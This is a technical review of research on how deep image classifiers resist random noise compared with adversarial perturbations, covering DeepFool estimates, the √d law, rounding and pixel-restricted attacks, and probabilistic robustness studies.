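No formula gives the worst-case distance of a deep network, so Franceschi and colleagues estimated it with DeepFool. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) multiplied the algorithm's final perturbation by 1.02 to make sure it crossed the boundary. They acknowledged that the method is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. It can only overestimate the distance, because any perturbation that changes the label is at least as large as the smallest one.

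DeepFool can greatly overestimate the size of the smallest perturbation. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) adds a step that turns the perturbation towards the perpendicular to the boundary. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this reduced the median Euclidean length of the perturbation from 0.31 to 0.09. The smallest perturbation must be perpendicular to the boundary, so the cosine of the angle between it and the boundary's normal should be 1. For DeepFool's perturbations, the cosine averaged 0.89 on the small LeNet network but 0.14 on the deeper ResNet-18.

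These comparisons do not include VGG-19, so the size of the error in the 2018 experiment is unknown. If DeepFool overestimated the Euclidean distance threefold, a measured ratio of 0.5√d would really be 1.5√d, more than three times the value for a flat boundary. The agreement with equation (4) would then be partly a coincidence, and the boundary would have to curve away from the picture in most random directions. The plot cannot rule out an error of this size, because a factor of three takes up only about 6% of the height of an axis covering eight powers of ten.

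The 2016 measurements by Fawzi and colleagues are less prone to this problem because both distances in their ratio came from a similar algorithm, so some of its error may cancel. In the 2018 experiment, only the worst-case distance comes from DeepFool, so its error does not cancel.

### Rounding to fewer brightness levels

A digital picture usually stores each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, which takes 8 bits. Storing it in fewer bits means rounding to a coarser scale. With a step of Δ, each value changes by at most Δ/2, so the usual model of rounding error is uniform noise from an ℓ∞ ball of radius Δ/2. Equation (4) then gives the largest step at which the label should survive with probability 98.5%:

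Δ = (2ζ₀/√π) · √d · ‖r∗∞(x)‖∞.

Equation (5) divides 255 by this step to get the number of levels the picture needs. The base-2 logarithm of that number is the number of bits.

If an adversary can change a picture's label by altering every colour value by 0.1 of a level, the predicted rounding step at d = 150,528 is 0.81 × 388 × 0.1, or about 31 levels. Rounding with this step leaves each colour value with about 8 options, which take 3 bits. It can move a value by up to 16 levels, about 160 times the change the adversary needs.

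Franceschi and colleagues compared the predicted number of bits with the number that 8,000 ImageNet images needed to keep their VGG-19 label. They again used ζ₀ = 0.72 without refitting it, and reported that the prediction was a good approximation. Most images kept their label at about 3 bits, despite obvious distortion. For example, the network still recognises a photograph of a pug at 3 bits but mislabels it at 1 and 2.

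Each halving of the worst-case distance should require one more bit. This follows from proportionality alone, but the predicted number of bits at a given distance also depends on ζ₀. With the directly calculated ratio of 0.64√d for random weights, the picture in the example would need about 2.4 bits instead of 3. An overestimate of the worst-case distance by DeepFool has the opposite effect, so the two errors may partly cancel.

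The rounding in the experiment also did not produce the independent uniform errors that the model assumes. Franceschi and colleagues used minimum-variance quantization, which fits the levels to each picture instead of spacing them evenly, and dithering, which scatters the rounding errors to make them less conspicuous.

It is also unclear how the 1.5% enters the measurement, since rounding a picture to a given number of bits produces a single result, not a distribution. For a flat boundary, doubling a rounding step that flips the label with probability 1.5% would raise that probability to only about 14%. If each data point is one picture, most pictures should therefore keep their label with at least one bit fewer than predicted. The prediction should then be close to an upper limit on the number of bits needed, and a curve through the middle of the points would mean that rounding flips labels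 more easily than the model implies.

### Noise on near-white pixels only

The last experiment used Gaussian noise that depends on the picture. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to pixels brighter than a threshold, with variance proportional to brightness, and scaled it so that every picture received the same total variance. A picture with few white pixels thus had all its noise concentrated on those few. They chose this design because the noise in real cameras also depends on the signal. For VGG-19 at ε = 15%, they predicted in equation (6) that

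½√d ≤ r_Σ,ε(x) / ‖r∗₂(x)‖₂ ≤ 2√d,

which is a range of 194 to 776. The limits are rounded versions of the constants for linear classifiers in Theorem 2. They were not fitted to these measurements, but they are narrower than what the theorem for nearly flat boundaries guarantees.

Over 30,000 ImageNet validation images, the ratio stayed roughly within this range, but could exceed the upper limit for images with many white pixels. The plot's vertical axis runs to 3,000, so the excess was probably not slight. Each point averages images with the same total whiteness, which hides the variation among them.

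Franceschi and colleagues suggest that the assumption of a random boundary direction fails here. White pixels often belong to the background, so their positions are related to what the network has learned to use or ignore. For a flat boundary at ε = 15%, the exact formula for Gaussian noise gives a ratio of about 375/√s, where s is the average squared gradient on the noisy pixels divided by the average over the whole picture. If the white pixels matter as much as any others, s is 1 and the ratio is about 375. The ratio exceeds 776 only if s is below about 0.23, which means the network is much less sensitive to the white areas than to the rest. This is plausible for a plain background. An overestimate by DeepFool cannot explain the excess, because it would make the ratio smaller.

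The same formula shows that equation (6) is a lenient test, because the ratio stays in range for any s between about 0.23 and 3.7, a sixteenfold span. Most pictures pass, which shows that concentrating noise on a subset of pixels seldom changes its effect drastically, but not that the boundary's direction is random.

### The evidence that boundaries are flat

To support the LAF condition, Franceschi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional cross-sections of the decision boundary of CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, near several photographs. Each cross-section contains the perpendicular to the boundary and one random direction. The boundary appears as a nearly straight line, so they concluded that the condition holds approximately, at least with high probability.

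A slice along a random direction shows roughly the average curvature over all directions. If the boundary curved strongly in 100 perpendicular directions and were flat in the other 150,000 or so, a typical slice would show only about 1/1,500 of that curvature. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar pattern near data points, where boundaries are flat in most directions and the network is most vulnerable in the few curved ones. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) also found that a flat-boundary model cannot fully explain why a single perturbation can change the labels of many pictures, and that curvature is needed.

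Uniform random noise also moves the picture in a random direction, so the average is the relevant quantity. The slices are therefore reasonable evidence for the version of LAF that allows rare exceptions, though not for the strict version. They are weaker evidence about noise confined to white pixels, which moves the picture in directions that a random slice seldom represents. A slice can also miss small patches of another label, and it gives evidence only about the distances it covers. At ε = 1.5% and p = 2, the noise moves an ImageNet picture about 180 times the worst-case distance, but the caption gives no scale, so it is unclear whether the slices extend that far.

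The slices and the noise measurements also come from different networks. The paper compares noise robustness with its bounds for only one deep network, VGG-19, and shows no slices of it. Both networks are convolutional and were trained on the same photographs, so the experiments cannot show how much the ratio depends on the architecture or the data.

Franceschi and colleagues also did not test a network with adversarial training, in which a network is trained on adversarial examples to make it more robust. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) presents new evidence that such training makes boundaries more linear. In an experiment by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut a normalised measure of the network's curvature from 74 to 1.7. But the median worst-case distance to the boundary was also about eleven times larger, at 1.01 against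 0.09 for an ordinary network of the same design. Flatness in the LAF sense depends on the product of curvature and this distance, which fell only about fourfold.

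## How later work cited, tested and extended the results

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, cite the 2018 paper once, in passing, among works connected with the 2016 analysis. They discuss the 2016 paper at more length because they generalise its √(d/m) law. Ford and colleagues cite the 2016 paper and a 2018 CVPR study of deep networks' geometry, but not the 2018 paper on uniform and Gaussian noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, also cite the 2016 paper but not the 2018 one. All three works are still relevant to the 2018 theorems because each compares real networks with the predictions for a flat boundary.

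### Attacks confined to some of the pixels

Godfrey and colleagues studied an adversary that can change only m of the d pixel values, picked at random, and must keep the ℓp norm of the change within a fixed limit. The 2016 and 2018 theorems don't cover this case.

They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the network's error and scales the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the budget. For each combination of budget and m, they sampled a new set of pixels for every image and recorded the share of images the network mislabelled after 16 steps. At a given budget, restricting the adversary made little difference until m fell below about a tenth of d.

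The success rate depended on the budget and on m almost entirely through one number:

budget × (m/d)^(1/p′).

When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against this number, the curves for different m nearly coincided for both p = 2 and p = ∞. For p = 2, this is the √(d/m) law of 2016. For p = ∞, the exponent is 1 instead of 1/2, so an adversary who controls 50 of 500 inputs needs ten times the budget of one who controls them all, compared with about 3.2 times for p = 2.

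A linear classifier behaves in the same way. If only m pixel values can be changed, the smallest perturbation that changes the label has norm |f(x)| / ‖w_S‖ₚ′, where w_S contains only the weights of those pixels. The sum of |wᵢ|^p′ over m random pixels is on average m/d of the sum over all d, and taking the p′-th root gives ‖w_S‖ₚ′ ≈ (m/d)^(1/p′) · ‖w‖ₚ′. This holds exactly on average only for p = ∞, where p′ = 1 and there is no root to take, although Godfrey and colleagues write it as an exact equality of averages. For other values of p, the formula is a good approximation if many weights contribute to the sum, but it overestimates the average ‖w_S‖ₚ′ if a few large weights dominate.

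The result for p = ∞ is consistent with the √d of the 2018 paper. An adversary limited to a single pixel value needs d times the budget of one who can change them all, while random noise on all the pixels needs only about √d times the worst-case distance. The factors differ because an adversary's changes add up and random ones mostly cancel. If every weight equals 1 and each pixel value may change by at most a, an adversary with all d pixels moves the score by d·a, and one with m pixels moves it by m·a, which is d/m times less. Random changes to all d pixels move it by only about a·√(d/3).

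At ImageNet resolution and ε = 1.5%, random noise must be about 310 times as large as the worst-case perturbation to change such a classifier's prediction. An adversary who controls about 490 randomly chosen pixel values out of 150,528 must change each one by as much as random noise would have to change all of them.

The rule is somewhat less accurate at p = 1, where the exponent is zero and success would be independent of m. But success at p = 1 depends on the largest weight among the available pixels, and a small sample usually misses the largest weights. If the weights are normally distributed, cutting MNIST's 784 pixels to 8 roughly halves the largest available weight, so the adversary needs about twice the budget. A correction based on this reasoning aligned the MNIST curves for the smallest m but overcorrected for somewhat larger m. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, success even fell at the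 highest budgets, which cannot happen with a working attack because a larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation. Godfrey and colleagues suspected a fault in their optimiser, so these p = 1 results are weak evidence about the networks themselves.

For p = 2 and p = ∞, the close match supports the view that ordinary networks are nearly linear around most images. A rival analysis by Shafahi and others, based on the geometry of high-dimensional data, gives a formula in which m has no effect when p is 2 or more. Godfrey and colleagues found no obvious way to fit that formula to their data, but they did not call it refuted, because it comes from a chain of inequalities rather than an exact calculation. Their own evidence is also limited, because a success rate averaged over thousands of images can hide large departures on individual ones.

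### Tests of the half-space formula

Ford and colleagues compared robustness to random noise and to adversarial perturbations more directly in 2019. If white noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value causes errors at rate μ, a flat boundary must lie at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) from the image. This is the exact Gaussian formula in another form. In their example, noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors on 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. The noise has a typical length of 5.54, but the boundary is only 0.23 away, about 1/24 of that length. In three dimensions, noise with the same σ would have a typical length of 0.17, so it would usually be too short to reach the boundary.

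They tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Some had ordinary training, some were trained on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training. For each test image, they found the σ that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results lay close to the line for a flat boundary. Each plotted point was the median of 50 images, which smooths out much of the variation between them.

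One photograph of a panda departs far from the formula. With noise at σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". If the boundary with that label were flat, it would lie at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph. An attack targeting that label succeeded at 0.189, which is fairly close. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, and a flat boundary at that distance would change the label of about 38% of the noisy copies.

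The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line. Its boundary was farther away than its errors in noise implied, so its robustness ratio was lower than that of a flat boundary. A boundary that curves around the image would have this effect. PGD may also have contributed because, like DeepFool, it can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it.

On MNIST, an adversarially trained network resisted small ℓ∞ attacks much better than an ordinary one but was less accurate under noise. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. With pepper noise, which turns random pixels black, it was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. The adversarially trained network appears to have learned to round each pixel value to black or white, a highly nonlinear function that removes small changes but enlarges any change that crosses the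 threshold.

This case weakens a recommendation by Ford and colleagues. They found that several published defences, which other researchers had already shown to be ineffective against attack, also failed to improve accuracy in Gaussian noise, and they suggested testing new defences in noise as a quick check. The MNIST network would fail that check even though its resistance to small ℓ∞ attacks is real.

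They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a boundary of any shape. It implies that if noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within σ·Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. In the CIFAR-10 example, that distance is 0.23. The inequality gives no bound for the original picture, which is the subject of the 2018 theorems.

### Why random tests miss the vulnerability

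Sutton and colleagues asked whether a network that keeps its answer under many random perturbations is safe from attack. They began with a flat boundary at distance r and noise drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius δ. Their Theorem 1 shows that the flip probability is at most

½ · (1 − r²/δ²)^(d/2).

If δ is a fixed multiple of r, this bound shrinks exponentially as d grows. When the noise is ten times the worst-case distance, the bound is about one in ten million for a CIFAR-10 image and below 10⁻³⁰⁰ for an ImageNet image.

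The theorem agrees with the √d law. Its bound is approximately ½·exp(−d·r²/(2δ²)), which stops being tiny once the noise length δ is of the order of √d·r. At δ = 0.43√d·r, where a flat boundary gives 1% flips, the bound is 3.3%. Sutton and colleagues fix the noise length as d grows, so the flips disappear, whereas Franceschi and colleagues fix the flip probability, so the necessary length grows. Noise of a fixed size per pixel gets longer as √d, and Sutton and colleagues warn that their conclusion needs care in that case.

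Their ImageNet experiment used 20,480 validation images and two networks, ResNet50 and the VGG-19 design that Franceschi and colleagues had tested. A search along a single gradient direction changed the label of 94.2% of the images that ResNet50 had classified correctly and 97.1% of those that VGG-19 had. They then tested each of these images with 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as long as the successful attack. Only 2.5% of the images for ResNet50 and 1.4% for VGG-19 changed label under any of these perturbations. The √d law predicts this stability, since for a flat boundary, noise must be about 180 times the worst-case distance to flip the label 1.5% of the time.

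The smaller pictures were much less stable. In a typical task of telling two CIFAR-10 classes apart, about 41% of the vulnerable images changed label under at least one of the 2,000 perturbations, which were again up to ten times as long as the attack. If the boundary were flat and lay at the distance of the attack, almost none of these changes would occur. But an attack along one gradient direction can easily overestimate the distance, and a flat boundary 1.6 times closer would give about 40%. Curvature could also produce extra label changes, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

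Sutton and colleagues extended the argument from one picture to whole classes of data. In their main model, the two classes fill overlapping balls whose centres are a small distance apart. As the dimension d grows, a linear classifier becomes almost always correct, almost every point has an error nearby, and random noise of fixed length almost never causes an error. They also allowed a wavy boundary with limited slope. The bounds are then informative only if the waves are usually small compared with the data's distance from the boundary, a requirement similar to LAF.

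In another model, the classes fill two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. Random noise of fixed length then flips labels at a rate that does not vanish as d grows. This agrees with the √d law. Points in a half-ball of radius 1 typically lie about 1/√d from the flat face, and √d times that distance is a constant, so noise of constant length is enough to flip labels. Sutton and colleagues concluded that a gap between the classes hides the vulnerability from random tests.

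They also argued that methods using random noise to detect or certify robustness need exponentially many samples, but this is true only if the noise is short compared with √d·r. If the noise is long enough to flip the label in 1% of draws, 300 draws have about a 95% chance of including a flip. If the boundary is flat, the estimated flip rate also gives an estimate of the worst-case distance.

The two groups disagree about whether training on noisy images helps. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved resistance to attack, while Sutton and colleagues saw little benefit on CIFAR-10 and a large loss of accuracy when the noise was strong. Part of the disagreement may come from how they measured success. Sutton and colleagues counted an image as vulnerable if any attack of length up to 5 worked, but successful attacks averaged a length of only about 1, so a network could double its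 distance from the boundary and still get nearly the same score. The average attack length did rise with the amount of training noise, but this may be partly because the samples for the less accurate networks were missing many of the images nearest the boundary.

### Probabilistic robustness

Since 2019, a separate line of research has examined how often random perturbations change a label. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, defines the probabilistic robustness of an input as the probability that its label stays the same under a perturbation drawn from a given distribution within a given radius. The 2018 paper instead fixes the probability and defines robustness by the corresponding noise scale. Zhao's guide lists 15 papers on estimating this probability and related quantities, but it cites neither the 2018 paper nor the 2016 one.

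The probability that noise changes the label is hard to estimate when such changes are rare. Plain sampling needs tens of millions of draws to measure a rate of one in ten million. As Zhao describes, Webb and others (2019) used adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. Tit and others built a more efficient variant in 2021, and in 2023 they used the network's gradients to guide the sampling.

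PROVEN, a method that Weng and others published in 2019, encloses the network's output between two linear functions and uses them to derive a guarantee on the probability without sampling. The LAF condition similarly encloses the boundary between two planes, but it is an assumption about the network, whereas PROVEN calculates its bounds from the network's layers.

Other researchers have tried to train networks to be robust to random noise. Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) devotes a chapter to training that balances average against worst-case performance. In 2025 Zhao still listed adversarial training designed for this kind of robustness as an open problem. A group that included Zhao published such a method the same year and a benchmark of training methods in 2026.

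*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap between random noise and attack. It too cites neither the 2016 nor the 2018 paper. The table shows its results for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, as the share of initially correct labels that stay correct when each pixel value changes by at most 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255.

| Largest change per pixel value | Uniform noise | Learned noise | PGD attack |
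|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 95.57% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 86.51% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 64.88% | 0.05% |

The gap was also wide for three other networks and on two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. At a perturbation size of 16/255, uniform noise left between 83% and 97% of labels unchanged, while AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, left at most 0.02% unchanged. All four networks use ResNet or VGG designs that are about a decade old.

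These figures fit the √d law but do not test it, because an average survival rate at a fixed noise size does not give the robustness ratio of any single image. The law does make the survival rates unsurprising. For a linear classifier with random weights and 3,072 inputs, uniform noise of 16/255 has at least a 1.5% chance of changing the label only if an adversary could change it by altering each input by less than 0.5/255.

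Engineers rarely know the distribution of the noise that will affect a system, and uniform or Gaussian noise is often just a convenient choice. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a model to find a distribution that flips labels as often as possible, which produced the learned noise in the table. The model draws low-resolution noise from a mixture of Gaussians and enlarges it to the size of the picture. In the version shown, the proportions of the mixture depend on the picture's true label. At 8/255, this noise flipped 13.5% of the labels, compared with 0.7% for uniform noise.

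One possible reason for the difference, based on Theorem 2 of the 2018 paper, is that training can find noise with more of its variance along the direction to the boundary. The comparison is loose because the theorem covers only noise centred on zero. The learned mixtures can have non-zero means, which add a fixed shift, as an attack would.

Wang and colleagues offer the learned figure as a conservative estimate of robustness, but their results show that the search can miss the most harmful noise. They prove that the worst noise that adapts to each picture is at least as harmful as the worst noise that ignores the picture. In the experiment at 8/255, however, 95.0% of labels stayed the same under noise adapted to the picture's features, compared with 91.1% under noise that ignored them. The true minimum for adaptive noise must therefore be lower than the reported 95.0%.
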